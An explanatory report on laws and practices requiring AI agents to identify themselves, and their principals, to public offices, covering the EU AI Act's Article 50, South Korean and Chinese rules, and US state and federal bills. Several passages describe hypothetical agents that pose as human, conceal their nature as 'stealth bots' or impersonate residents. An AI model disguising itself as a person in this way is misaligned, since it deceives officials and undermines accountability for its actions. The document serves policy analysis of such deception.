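# Requiring AI agents to identify themselves when they deal with public institutions

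## What does it mean for an AI agent to identify itself to a public institution?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, such as filling in a form or writing to an office, with little supervision. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves its user to act on the answers, whereas an agent can open the website, attach the documents, send the message and return a week later to check on it. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use the word more broadly and count today's consumer chatbots as agents too, because most of them can search the web. The broader sense loses the distinction between a person sending a letter that AI drafted and software sending the letter itself.

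Tax offices, courts, benefit agencies and councils mostly designed their procedures for human beings. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) writes that most online services are built on the assumption that whoever uses the account is also the person making the request. Solicitors, accountants and carers already act for other people, usually through specialist routes, but an AI agent can use the ordinary route.

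An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is the company or person that runs it, which may be a technology firm, a claims company or the principal, if the software runs on the principal's own computer. A mandate is a checkable record of what the principal allows the agent to do, within what limits and until when. An instruction typed into a chat window is not a mandate, because nobody outside the conversation can check it.

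### What an office may want to know

An office that deals with an agent may want to know four things: whether the agent is an AI, who runs it, whom it acts for, and what it is allowed to do. Knowing one of these does little to establish the others. If a caller says only that it is an AI assistant, the clerk still doesn't know whose tax bill is in dispute. A tax office may also know exactly which clients an accountancy firm represents without knowing that software now files their returns.

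*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of an AI agent's "identity": the underlying trained model, the particular configuration with its instructions and tools, the process running on a given machine at a given moment, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. The delegated authority is the most useful to a public office because it leads back to someone with legal standing, which the agent itself lacks. The model's name helps little because the same model may be writing for thousands of other residents.

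An office can learn these facts through disclosure, authentication or detection. Disclosure is a statement by an agent, or by those behind it, that the agent is an AI. The statement may also name the operator, the principal and the task, but by itself it does not prove any of this. Because disclosure depends on someone choosing to make it, a clerk who receives none cannot conclude that a person is writing. The writer may be an undeclared agent, which is an agent that does not say it is one.

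A credential is a digitally signed token that proves something about its holder, and authentication is a technical check that whoever presents the credential controls it. What the office learns depends on which credential it checks. A resident's login identifies the resident's account, an operator's signature identifies the operator, and only a signed mandate can show what the agent may do. Otsuka and colleagues stress that even a perfect credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do next, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

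Detection needs no cooperation from the agent, because the office infers from the traffic or the text that software is at work. Some Dutch municipalities have recognised AI-written tax objections by their mistakes, according to NL Times' *AI-generated objections overwhelm Dutch municipalities* (2024); one objection complained of noise and vibration from a mill that had been gone for 50 years. Such a mistake suggests that an AI wrote the text, but does not show whether an agent or a person sent it. In Loosemore's judgement, traffic analysis may sometimes detect automation but cannot reliably establish that a customer authorised the software.

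| What the office wants to know | Disclosure | Authentication | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the actor an AI? | Yes, if the statement is honest | Only if the credential is one that agents alone hold | Sometimes, as a probability |
| Who runs it? | If the statement includes it and is honest | Yes, with an operator's credential | Rarely |
| For whom does it act? | If the statement includes it and is honest | Partly with a login, fully with a signed mandate | No |
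| What may it do? | If the statement includes it and is honest | Only with a signed mandate | No |

### A resident's agent contests a tax valuation

In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an AI agent called OpenClaw whether the council tax band of Loosemore's house was fair compared with the neighbours'. (Council tax is a British local tax that depends on a home's value band.) The agent reported that the band was higher than all of theirs and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped it there, but believes it would otherwise have compared floor areas from energy certificates, measured the neighbours' extensions on official maps, downloaded past sale prices, written an appeal and submitted it, all for one click and about 12 pence. None of these untested steps is unusual.

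A resident who thinks their home's valuation is too high might tell an AI agent to contest it. The agent can contact the tax office in several ways, and what the office sees depends a good deal on which one it uses.

If the resident logs in to the office's website and lets the agent work in the same browser, the server may receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals that the resident's own clicks would produce. The office then knows whose account is in use, and so probably whom the agent acts for, but it has no sign that software is clicking and no record of who runs the software or what the resident allowed. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action. Some agents instead run in a browser in the operator's cloud and sign their requests, which lets the office check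 the operator as well.

The clerk has less information with an email, seeing only an address, a name and the text of the objection, perhaps with the valuation notice attached. Fluent legal prose may make the clerk suspect AI, but the email would look the same whether an agent wrote and sent it or the resident drafted it with a chatbot and sent it themselves. An address at an operator's domain would be a clue, but there is no such clue when the agent writes from the resident's own mailbox.

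A clerk answering the telephone hears a voice and may see a phone number. Schmitz and colleagues list speech synthesis among the tools that let agents take over follow-up calls and enquiries about progress. Asking for a reference number or date of birth confirms only that the caller has the resident's details, which an agent working for the resident would also have. Unless the agent discloses that it is an AI, the clerk can judge only by how the voice sounds and how the caller speaks.

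A direct machine connection, or application programming interface (API), lets one computer system send structured requests to another without a web page. The office can issue the operator a credential beforehand, so it knows which organisation is calling. In the scheme that Loosemore proposes, the service first checks the operator's digital signature, then whether the resident's permission covers this exact action and is still in force. The service also applies its own limits, whatever the permission allows. This route can supply the most information if the office has built it and the credentials are fine-grained enough. Often the credentials are too broad. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run their agents on shared API keys. A valid shared key identifies the company but not which of its agents is calling.

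### Where the answer matters

How much an office loses by not knowing depends on the procedure.

Some procedures, such as petitions, consultations on local plans and comments on proposed rules, count people, or officials read them as if they did. In these procedures, it matters that every submission has its own principal, who exists and agreed to it. Whether AI helped with the wording is a separate matter. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* describes how a go-kart track's supporters, aided by AI, made 3,682 submissions when its lease came under threat. Each submission could have come from a different real person with a real opinion.

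An office that pays out money needs to know who is claiming and whether that person authorised the claim. It also needs to know the agent's mandate, since a resident who lets an agent check an entitlement has not necessarily allowed it to change the bank account. However, a claimant can pass every identity check and still attach a false document. The cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected include attempts to obtain a Brazilian disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates.

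Other procedures require someone to answer for a statement. A tax return, a court claim or a challenge to another voter's registration can have consequences for the person who files it and for others, and an agent cannot bear those consequences. If an agent's objection blames a mill that no longer exists, the office must be able to raise the error with a principal, and perhaps with the operator whose software produced it. Loosemore cautions that calling someone the principal does not settle who is liable when things go wrong.

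In other services, staff time is scarce and the effort required of users has kept demand down. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the British civic-technology charity mySociety, gives planning objections, letters to elected representatives, freedom-of-information requests and consultation responses as examples. Fewer people use these than might, because the process takes time or expertise. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and Schmitz and colleagues note that some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Knowing the principal helps an office somewhat more than knowing that an AI wrote the letter, because the office can then limit how many requests one person makes, though neither lets it limit how long each request is.

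All of this concerns agents from outside the institution. An institution's own chatbot is easier to identify, because the institution chose it and can label it. The Dutch municipality of Montferland, for example, has a chatbot that gives residents general information around the clock. The British guidance *AI Insights Integrated Agents* recommends an internal inventory of the agents inside government, with a detailed description of what each one does, but no office can keep such a list of the agents that residents send.

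### How far agents have reached public services

Writing in August 2026, Loosemore found that AI-assisted submissions were adding to the volume or complexity of work in some services in Britain and abroad, but that autonomous agents were not yet arriving in large numbers. The published cases involve people, professional representatives and campaigns that use AI, which Loosemore distinguishes from agents that use a service on delegated authority.

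The briefing reports that one Dutch municipality received 400% more objections after a company began selling an AI service that contests property-tax valuations. NL Times gives the same figure, citing Daniël Verloop, an AI specialist at Montferland, who dated the surge to late 2022 and early 2023 and attributed it to an entrepreneur with an AI model for mass objections. ChatGPT was only just reaching the public then. Firms in this business asked clients to fill in an online form and automated the rest, so the case resembles a claims company with good software more than a resident with a personal agent.

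Other factors besides AI also pushed objections up. Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), the annual letter of the Dutch valuation regulator, reports that home valuations rose by an average of 17% in the 2023 round, when owners or their representatives contested the values of 685,000 homes. By 2026 that number had fallen to 220,000. Homes contested through "no cure, no pay" firms fell from 305,000 to 36,000, which the regulator credits to government measures against those firms, including a law aimed at their profits. Filings dropped while AI models were improving, because the money to be made from them had changed. The regulator could count the objections filed through these firms only because municipalities could identify them, so hidden filers were never the main difficulty.

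Objections made without these firms rose instead in the last year, from about 132,000 homes to 184,000. The regulator does not attribute the rise to AI. Valuations had gone up by a further 10.6%, and the latest count includes objections that municipalities settled informally. There are fewer direct reports of AI use. When the newspaper De Telegraaf surveyed all 342 municipalities in 2024, 120 replied; 55 of them reported more objections, and nine had noticed AI-generated ones.

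Schmitz and colleagues searched much more widely, screening 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries. They kept 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, where officials or a reputable outside source attributed a surge in demand to AI; officials did so in 58 of them. In 87% of the cases, the mechanism was legally sophisticated text that was easy to produce, and in almost all of those cases, people handled the rest of the process themselves. The study found more advanced use, such as agents navigating websites on their own, "not yet evident". Its method cannot show how common these surges are or how much of any one surge AI caused. It cites an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini ask for help dealing with government, which gives some idea of how many people already use AI when they write to a public office.

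There are early signs that software is contacting public institutions directly. Burnes Center for Social Change's *AI agents are coming for government*, which features Boston's chief information officer, describes a growing share of traffic to government sites as coming from machines. Some of this machine traffic is harmless search, and some is scraping whose purpose is unclear. Both involve reading web pages, which is still some way short of filing an appeal, as an agent might.

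The shortage of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Most cases in Schmitz and colleagues' dataset were included because officials or specialists noticed something odd in what people were sending. The content of a long letter can reveal that AI wrote it, but entries in the short fields of an online form look the same whether a person or an agent typed them. If agents completed such forms through residents' own accounts, an office might see only a rise in filings, which could have several other explanations.

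## What does European law require an AI agent to disclose?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, its Article 50(1) has required providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". A provider is the party that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. Article 50(5) adds that the information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction. *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces both paragraphs from the consolidated text of July 2026. Neither paragraph mentions the person for whom a system acts.

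A resident who sends an agent to the tax office has no duty under Article 50 to disclose it. The company that offers the agent (the "provider") must make it identify itself. A business that uses an agent under its own authority (a "deployer" in the Act) is in much the same position as the resident. Article 50 gives deployers duties over emotion recognition, the sorting of people by biometric data, deepfakes and some texts published to inform the public, none of which covers a letter to a tax office. A claims firm that sends objections with another company's agent can therefore leave disclosure to that company. But if the firm modifies the agent and puts it into service under its own name, the firm becomes a provider too.

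The AI Act does not define an agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call this a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems rather than particular designs, and argue that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. They also distinguish the company that offers an agent from the company that trained its model, since the Act gives each separate duties. Article 50(1) applies to the company that offers the agent. An amending law of July 2026 added the term "agentic AI" to the Act, but only as an example in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI products. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed, Al Bataineh and colleagues (2026) note that such a code is not a legal definition, and that agents fall under Article 50 by interpretation rather than through any provision written for them.

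### Which interactions count

That interpretation comes from guidelines by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they would apply only once formally adopted, after all the translations were ready. The EU published them in the Official Journal, where its legal acts appear, on 12 November as C/2026/6005, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026). The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now offers the other language versions. For about three months, providers therefore had a binding duty but only provisional guidance on how to meet it. Since the Commission gave translation as the reason for the delay,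 there is little reason to think the substance changed between July and November.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes them as intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

The July text, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), sets four conditions for the duty, all of which must hold. There must be an AI system, which excludes an ordinary out-of-office reply. The system must also be intended to interact, meaning it is capable of a two-way exchange with a person. Email, telephone and online interfaces all qualify, a single message with a single reply can be enough, and the person need not have started the exchange. An objection that a tax office has to answer fits this description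 fairly well.

The interaction must also be direct, meaning the AI itself communicates with the person. If a resident asks a chatbot for a draft, reads it and sends it, the resident is the one dealing with the office, and the duty does not apply. The Commission accepts this only where people have properly reviewed the AI's output and sent it themselves. It is not enough that someone could have stepped in. If a resident glances at a letter and clicks "approve", and the agent then sends it, the resident has probably met neither condition. How thorough the review must be is less clear. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* does not accept a spelling or grammar check as human review of AI-written texts on matters of public interest, which come under Article 50(4), but the guidelines set no comparable test for correspondence.

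Finally, the system must interact with natural persons, meaning human beings rather than organisations or machines. An official at work is still a natural person, and the Commission explicitly includes people who represent or act for a legal entity.

### Naming the person behind the agent

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines specifically covers agents that can interact with the people instructing them or with others they meet while carrying out a task, such as making a booking or managing correspondence. In the July text, the European Commission writes that agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". For the property-tax objection, the agent must tell the clerk that it is an AI and that it is writing for the resident.

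A provider often cannot know in advance whom its agent will meet, so the Commission says the provider should design and instruct the agent to identify itself by default wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a human being. The duty still applies in a chain of agents if one of them ends up dealing with a person. At key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result, the agent should also remind the person instructing it that it is an AI.

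It is doubtful that the Act requires an agent to name its principal. Article 50(1) requires providers only to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines are inconsistent about whether anything more must be disclosed. Under their passage on content, the notice need only disclose the "artificial, non-human nature" of the counterpart, and their model wording for a chatbot banner does not name anyone.

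The argument for reading the Article more broadly rests on its purpose. The Commission cites the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its aims. These include reducing impersonation and fraud and helping people decide how far to trust what they are told. A chatbot on a company's website plainly belongs to that company, but an agent that contacts someone by email could belong to anyone. Paragraph 31 therefore refers to the delegation of authority and to accountability for the consequences.

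This is a good reason to have such a rule, but a weaker reason to read one into a sentence that does not contain it, especially when a breach can lead to a large fine. An authority could rely on the Article's own words to penalise a provider whose agent posed as a human. But if the agent had admitted to being an AI and only failed to say for whom it acted, the authority would have to persuade a court that the Commission's reading was right. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) also proposes that agents identify themselves and their principals, but as a norm for developers and online platforms to adopt. It argues that platforms cannot be expected to honour delegated access when they cannot verify who the agent and its principal are.

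The guidelines do not require the disclosure to be verifiable. They mention credentials as one way to disclose, "to the extent feasible", and suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold attestations of an agent's identity and authorisations. A plain sentence at the top of an email would also meet the requirement, although the office receiving it could not check it.

Requiring an agent to name its principal would matter less in a tax case than in a general enquiry or a comment on a local plan. A tax objection is of little use unless it identifies the taxpayer, but in the other cases the sender's name may be missing or may not help the office identify the sender. When a resident hires a claims firm and the firm's agent writes to the office, paragraph 31 does not specify whether the agent should name the firm or the resident. Nor does it require the agent to name its operator or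 state what it is allowed to do, so even a fully compliant agent may leave the office without two of the four facts it might want.

### Where the duty stops

Article 50(1) makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, in the circumstances, that the other party is an AI. The European Commission would confine this exception to cases where "almost no doubt" remains. Its examples include a coding assistant available only to professional developers and an internal tool for trained staff. Those users have chosen or been trained on a tool they know to be AI, whereas a tax clerk opening the post has not. The Commission adds that people's general awareness that agents exist does not mean they recognise one when they meet it. A provider would struggle to argue that fluent legal prose makes it obvious that its agent is an AI.

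The Act also exempts individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity from its duties on deployers. This presumably covers a resident contesting the tax on their own home. The provider's agent must still identify itself, and responsibility for this rests entirely with the provider. If the resident does something that keeps the announcement from reaching the clerk, they have not breached Article 50, although other laws may apply.

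The Act exempts much free and open-source AI, but not systems that fall under Article 50, so a developer who releases a complete agent for anyone to download has the same disclosure duty as a company that charges for one. Developers of separate components, such as a model or a software tool that is not an AI system, have no such duty, though the Commission encourages them to build in something similar. If a resident with some technical skill assembles an agent from free components and runs it at home, none of the component makers has a duty to make it disclose anything. It is also not obvious that the Act's concept of a provider was meant to cover a private person with a single user.

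The disclosure requirement has two smaller exclusions. It does not cover systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public can use them to report offences. It also does not cover systems that researchers use only to test whether people can tell an AI from a human.

### The rule applied to a tax objection

An AI agent that writes and sends an email to the tax office is interacting directly with whoever reads it. The Commission gives the example of an agent's email with an AI label at the top. A label hidden in the file's metadata would not satisfy Article 50(1), because the reader has to be able to see it. A clerk should not expect a label on a letter that a resident drafted with a chatbot and then sent, so a missing label is weak evidence that no AI was used.

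At the start of a phone call, the agent should say that it is an AI. A distinctive tone is not enough by itself. The provider must design the agent to disclose what it is if the clerk asks whether the caller is human. The duty also applies to each new person, so if the clerk passes the call to a colleague, the agent should tell the colleague too. The Commission recommends reminders in riskier contexts, including legal assistance and complaints handling.

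It is much less clear whether an agent must identify itself when it submits an online form. Suppose the agent works in the resident's browser, logs in and submits the objection. If software then processes the form from start to finish, the agent has only exchanged data with a website and never interacts with a human being, so the provider does nothing wrong if the office is not told. If a clerk reads the objection and replies through the same portal, there is a reasonable case that this is an interaction, since the agent has produced content that calls for a human response. The guidelines require disclosure wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely, which would favour adding a sentence in the free-text box. But they do not discuss forms, and a form made up of tick boxes and figures may have nowhere to put such a sentence. A provider whose agent did not identify itself would therefore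 have an arguable defence.

The Commission says the duty does not cover systems that operate solely through machine-to-machine communication, or background calls between AI systems whose outputs are not intended to reach a human being. An agent therefore need not identify itself when it queries the office's database for a neighbour's valuation or talks only to the office's own chatbot. The duty applies once the conversation moves to a member of staff. An objection that arrives through a direct machine connection and then reaches a clerk falls between these cases, much like the form.

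Article 50(2) partly fills this gap by requiring providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text and to make a means of detecting it available. This duty has also applied since 2 August, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. It applies to text whoever sends it, so in principle it covers a letter that a resident drafted with a chatbot, unless the AI only did standard editing. However, the office has to check for the mark, and the European Commission exempts an agent's web requests and browser actions, along with very short outputs such as single words. An agent that fills in and submits a form may therefore leave no mark, even when its provider follows both rules.

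### Who enforces it

National market surveillance authorities, which each member state appoints to check products, do most of the enforcing. The Commission's AI Office takes over when the same company provides both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, or when the system is built into a very large online platform or search engine. A leading AI company's own agent would come under the AI Office, while a small firm's property-tax agent built on that company's model would normally come under a national authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI systems used by the EU's own institutions.

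A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €60,000.

Authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a legal person such as a municipality. But a tax office has to notice the agent before it can complain, and it will often need to work out whose product it was. The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, which companies can sign to show that they comply, covers the marking of text and images but not the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. Providers therefore have no approved checklist for this duty, and each decides how its agent should meet it.

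No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50(1) in its first four months, so paragraph 31 remains untested. The regime is so new that the lack of fines is little evidence of whether providers are complying. The Commission calls its guidelines a first interpretation and plans to review them in light of enforcement and court rulings.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also places the duty on businesses. Article 31 requires a company that offers a product or service based on generative or "high-impact" AI to notify users in advance. The Act defines a user as someone who receives the product or service. The definition covers a resident who signs up for an agent, but an official who receives the agent's letter is not a user in any ordinary sense. The European rule is broader on this point because it protects anyone who interacts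 with the system.

Syed and colleagues list China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI as binding on services offered to the public but not specific to agents. Article 12 requires providers to label generated content such as images and videos, so it is closer to the EU's marking rule than to a requirement that agents identify themselves. Neither Article 12 nor South Korea's Article 31 requires an agent to say who it is acting for.

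## Do American laws require an agent to identify itself to the government?

No US federal statute requires an AI agent to identify itself to a public office. Ungovr's *United States*, part of an online tracker of AI law, lists no comprehensive federal statute on the behaviour of AI systems as of mid-2026. The states have legislated more, but their disclosure laws mostly require businesses to tell customers, and agencies to tell citizens, that they are using AI. Hardly any state requires an agent acting for a citizen or a lobbyist to tell an agency that it is an AI. The closest laws cover public meetings and requests for government records, and they limit who may take part, or how often, without requiring an agent to identify itself.

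### Whom the state laws protect

| Law | Who must disclose | To whom | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (as amended in 2025) | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers | The consumer | When the consumer clearly asks | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Texas, HB 149 (in force since January 2026) | State and local agencies | The consumer | No later than the start of the interaction | $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation left uncorrected; $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be corrected |
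| California, bot law (in force since July 2019) | Anyone who uses a bot to mislead | Any person in California, including an agency | When the aim is to drive a sale or sway an election | None of its own |

Utah has a stricter rule for licensed professionals, who must disclose AI use at the start of a high-risk exchange even if the client does not ask. Neither Utah rule covers a tax clerk dealing with an agent, because the clerk is not buying anything. The Texas law defines a consumer as a resident acting in an individual or household capacity, which excludes an official at work. If a homeowner's AI agent questioned a valuation by a Texas appraisal district and the district's chatbot replied, the chatbot would have to disclose that it was an AI, but the agent would not.

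Washington will soon follow the same pattern. According to Ungovr's *Washington*, from 1 January 2028 HB 1170 will require government agencies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, and large AI providers to embed a mark in the media their systems generate. HB 2225, a law on companion chatbots, takes effect a year earlier and requires disclosure at the start of every conversation, with hourly reminders for minors.

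California's state agencies already have to label AI-generated messages about services and benefits and explain how to reach a human employee. BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 2412* (2026) describes a proposal to extend the label to the agencies' communications with the public generally. In Congress, BillSponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025) summarises a bill that would stop chatbots from claiming to be human, mainly to protect children. Legislators wrote these rules to protect the weaker party in an exchange, who is seldom a government official.

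Some older federal laws may unintentionally cover AI agents. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists to register and name their clients, and an official can ask a lobbyist during a conversation whom they represent. But the Act defines a lobbyist as an individual, so it is uncertain how it would treat a firm whose software made all the contacts. The Act also doesn't cover public comments that an agency has invited on a proposed rule.

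Federal telephone rules require calls that use an artificial voice to state at the start who is responsible for them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) notes that the Federal Communications Commission extended its robocall law to scams that use AI voice clones. Read literally, the telephone rules would require an AI agent that calls a tax office to say who is responsible for the call, but not to disclose that it is an AI. Regulators wrote the rules to address mass calling, and nobody appears to have applied them to an AI assistant calling for a resident.

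### California's bot law and the bill to widen it

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the user also means to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to bring about a sale or "to influence a vote in an election". Suppose a campaign's agent poses as a worried homeowner and emails an air-quality board to oppose a proposed rule. The campaign is selling nothing, and the board's vote is not an election. The law therefore does not appear to cover lobbying a regulator or contesting a tax bill.

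The gap comes from this short list of purposes. The law's definition of a person includes government agencies, so using an AI sales agent that posed as human to win a city contract could well break the law. The user can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that the agent is a bot. The statute sets no penalty of its own, so prosecutors have to rely on more general law, such as the state's unfair-competition statute.

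The law's definition of a bot causes another difficulty. It covers an automated online account where something other than a person is behind all, or substantially all, of the activity. *I Smell a Bot*, a Houston Law Review article on the law, points out that this allows for some direct human control. Even so, a resident's own mailbox would hardly meet the definition if an agent sent one objection from it among hundreds of messages the resident typed.

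California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed most of these limits, including the requirement of a sale or an election. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot in its first message, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead anyone about this. The bill kept government agencies in its definition of a person, so a resident's agent would have had to tell a tax office that it was a bot. The attorney general and local prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

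AB 410 would also have placed the duty to disclose on the user, whereas Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places it on the provider. A resident whose agent did not disclose that it was a bot could have faced the penalty personally, perhaps without knowing how the agent introduced itself. The bill would have required the bot to say only that it was a bot, not to name its operator or principal.

The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, Microsoft supported it, and the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no opposition. But the Senate Appropriations Committee held it back on 29 August 2025. It was still there in April 2026, when the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) listed it as pending. The legislature finished its two-year session on 31 August, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California Legislation* (2026),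 and California bills do not carry over into a new session. So AB 410 has almost certainly lapsed, and supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### California decides that an agent is not a "person"

California did pass a different law, SB 1159, in the same session. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for such laws. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) amends seven public participation laws, which cover public and legislative records, state and local meetings, rulemaking and administrative hearings, environmental review and the coast. Under all seven, words such as "person" and "member of the public" no longer include AI systems or autonomous agents.

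An agent therefore has no right of its own to request a document or speak at a council meeting, and it never clearly had one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) observed that no government agency was treating AI as a person and it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have".

The more practical provision came from amendments that the same committee proposed. People may use agents for their own dealings with an agency if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A resident can send an agent to request one planning file without telling the city that an agent is involved. If the agent files 400 requests in an afternoon, the resident loses this protection. The law sets no numerical limit, so each agency has to decide where ordinary participation ends. It is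 also unclear how the test applies to companies. They remain persons under several of these laws, but the express permission to use agents mentions only natural persons.

SB 1159 also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" engaged with an agency. The ban applies to agencies generally, including those not covered by the seven participation laws. A campaign that invents residents, or signs real residents' names without their consent, would clearly breach it. An agent that files an objection in its owner's name and on its owner's instructions probably would not, because a real person has chosen to engage and the law allows software to help. It is harder to say whether the ban covers an agent that tells a clerk on the telephone that it is human. Its owner has engaged with the agency, but no natural person made the call, and a prosecutor would also need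 to show that the owner knew what the agent would say.

The new law therefore prohibits some lies but not silence, and it specifies no penalty. It lets agencies check for AI with the verification tools that another California law requires large AI providers to offer. But the Assembly committee's analysis describes these as tools for recognising audio, images and video from a provider's own systems, so they would be little use on an emailed comment.

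### Public-records requests

Agencies have a stronger reason to care whether software is behind a public records request, because each request can require staff to search files, remove sensitive material and reply by a deadline. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee warned that an agent could file thousands of requests in an afternoon, and that most records laws provide no way to distinguish a human requester from an automated one.

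Since 2017, Washington State's *RCW 42.56.080* has let an agency deny a "bot request" if the same requester sends several within 24 hours and answering them would excessively interfere with the agency's other essential work. A bot request is one that the agency reasonably believes a program generated automatically. The requester does not have to declare that the request is automated, and the agency has to justify the refusal.

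Illinois is the clearest exception to the general pattern. Since 1 January 2026, a public body there that reasonably believes a request did not come from a person may ask the requester to confirm, orally or in writing, that they are one. It has five business days to ask, its deadline for answering the request is paused in the meantime, and it may deny the request if 30 days pass without confirmation. But the duty to confirm arises only when the public body is suspicious, and a resident who sent an AI agent can truthfully confirm being a person without mentioning the agent.

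Such a rule can easily become too broad. An earlier Illinois proposal defined "automated request" to include any request an agency reasonably believed someone had drafted with AI help (Illinois General Assembly, 2025). This definition would have put a journalist who used a chatbot to tidy up a letter in the same category as software that files requests on its own.

### Bills on undeclared bots

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), H.R. 9915, explicitly counts AI agents as bots. A bot becomes a "stealth bot" if it visits a website without first disclosing its identity and purpose, in particular by failing to send a valid and accurate user-agent string. This string is a line of text in which a browser or other program names itself when it requests a page. The program writes the line itself, so the line does not prove the program's identity.

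The draft of 17 July contains two prohibitions, and using a stealth bot does not by itself breach either. One forbids sending a stealth bot to a site in a manner "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" the site's technical or commercial operation. An agent that files a single government form does not do this, even if it does not identify itself. A large number of filings might slow down the website. But if the website keeps working and the burden falls on the staff who read the filings, the wording fits poorly, because their work is neither technical nor commercial.

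The other prohibition applies even without a burden. It forbids anyone to intentionally misrepresent, conceal or obscure a bot's nature so that it appears to be a human user, "for use in connection with a generative AI model or service". That phrase may be aimed at companies that collect web pages to train or supply AI models, but read literally, it also covers an agent that runs on such a model. A provider that deliberately disguised its agent as a person so that it could use a benefits portal might therefore breach the prohibition with a single form. A resident who lets an agent work in an ordinary browser is in a better position, because the browser sends its usual user-agent string and somebody would have to prove that the resident or the provider intended the agent to pass as human.

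Representative Laurel Lee of Florida introduced the bill with two colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. It would take effect 180 days after enactment. Penalties would go up to $53,000 per violation, and both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, and the states could sue. Even if a bot fully complied, an office would learn little, because the bot would disclose its own identity and purpose to the website's operator without naming its principal. The bill would not apply to telephone calls.

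New York's legislature has passed a narrower bill, S9934, to protect news publishers. It would require companies to disclose when their bots, including AI agents, access a news organisation's site, with penalties of up to $15,000 per day. Despite its headline, Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) reported on 8 June that the bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval. The bill would not protect public offices' websites.

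### A registry of trusted agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is a more useful model, although it is about shopping and social media. It would give users the right to appoint an agent on large online platforms, and in return the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC. Warner's office (2026) describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". These agents would have to make clear to third-party websites that they have valid authorisation.

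The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require the FTC to write rules ensuring that requests made on a user's behalf can be verified and that users can easily withdraw their permission. The federal standards institute, NIST, would identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity and registration, and for credentials that limit what the agent may do. Agents would also have to keep records of their actions. Together, these measures could establish who runs an agent and what its user has allowed, which none of the state disclosure laws does.

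The bill would not give government offices these checks. It covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, and it defines their providers as consumer-facing communications, retail or information services. A state tax portal is not any of these in the ordinary sense. Tech Policy Press describes the bill as an e-commerce consumer-protection measure.

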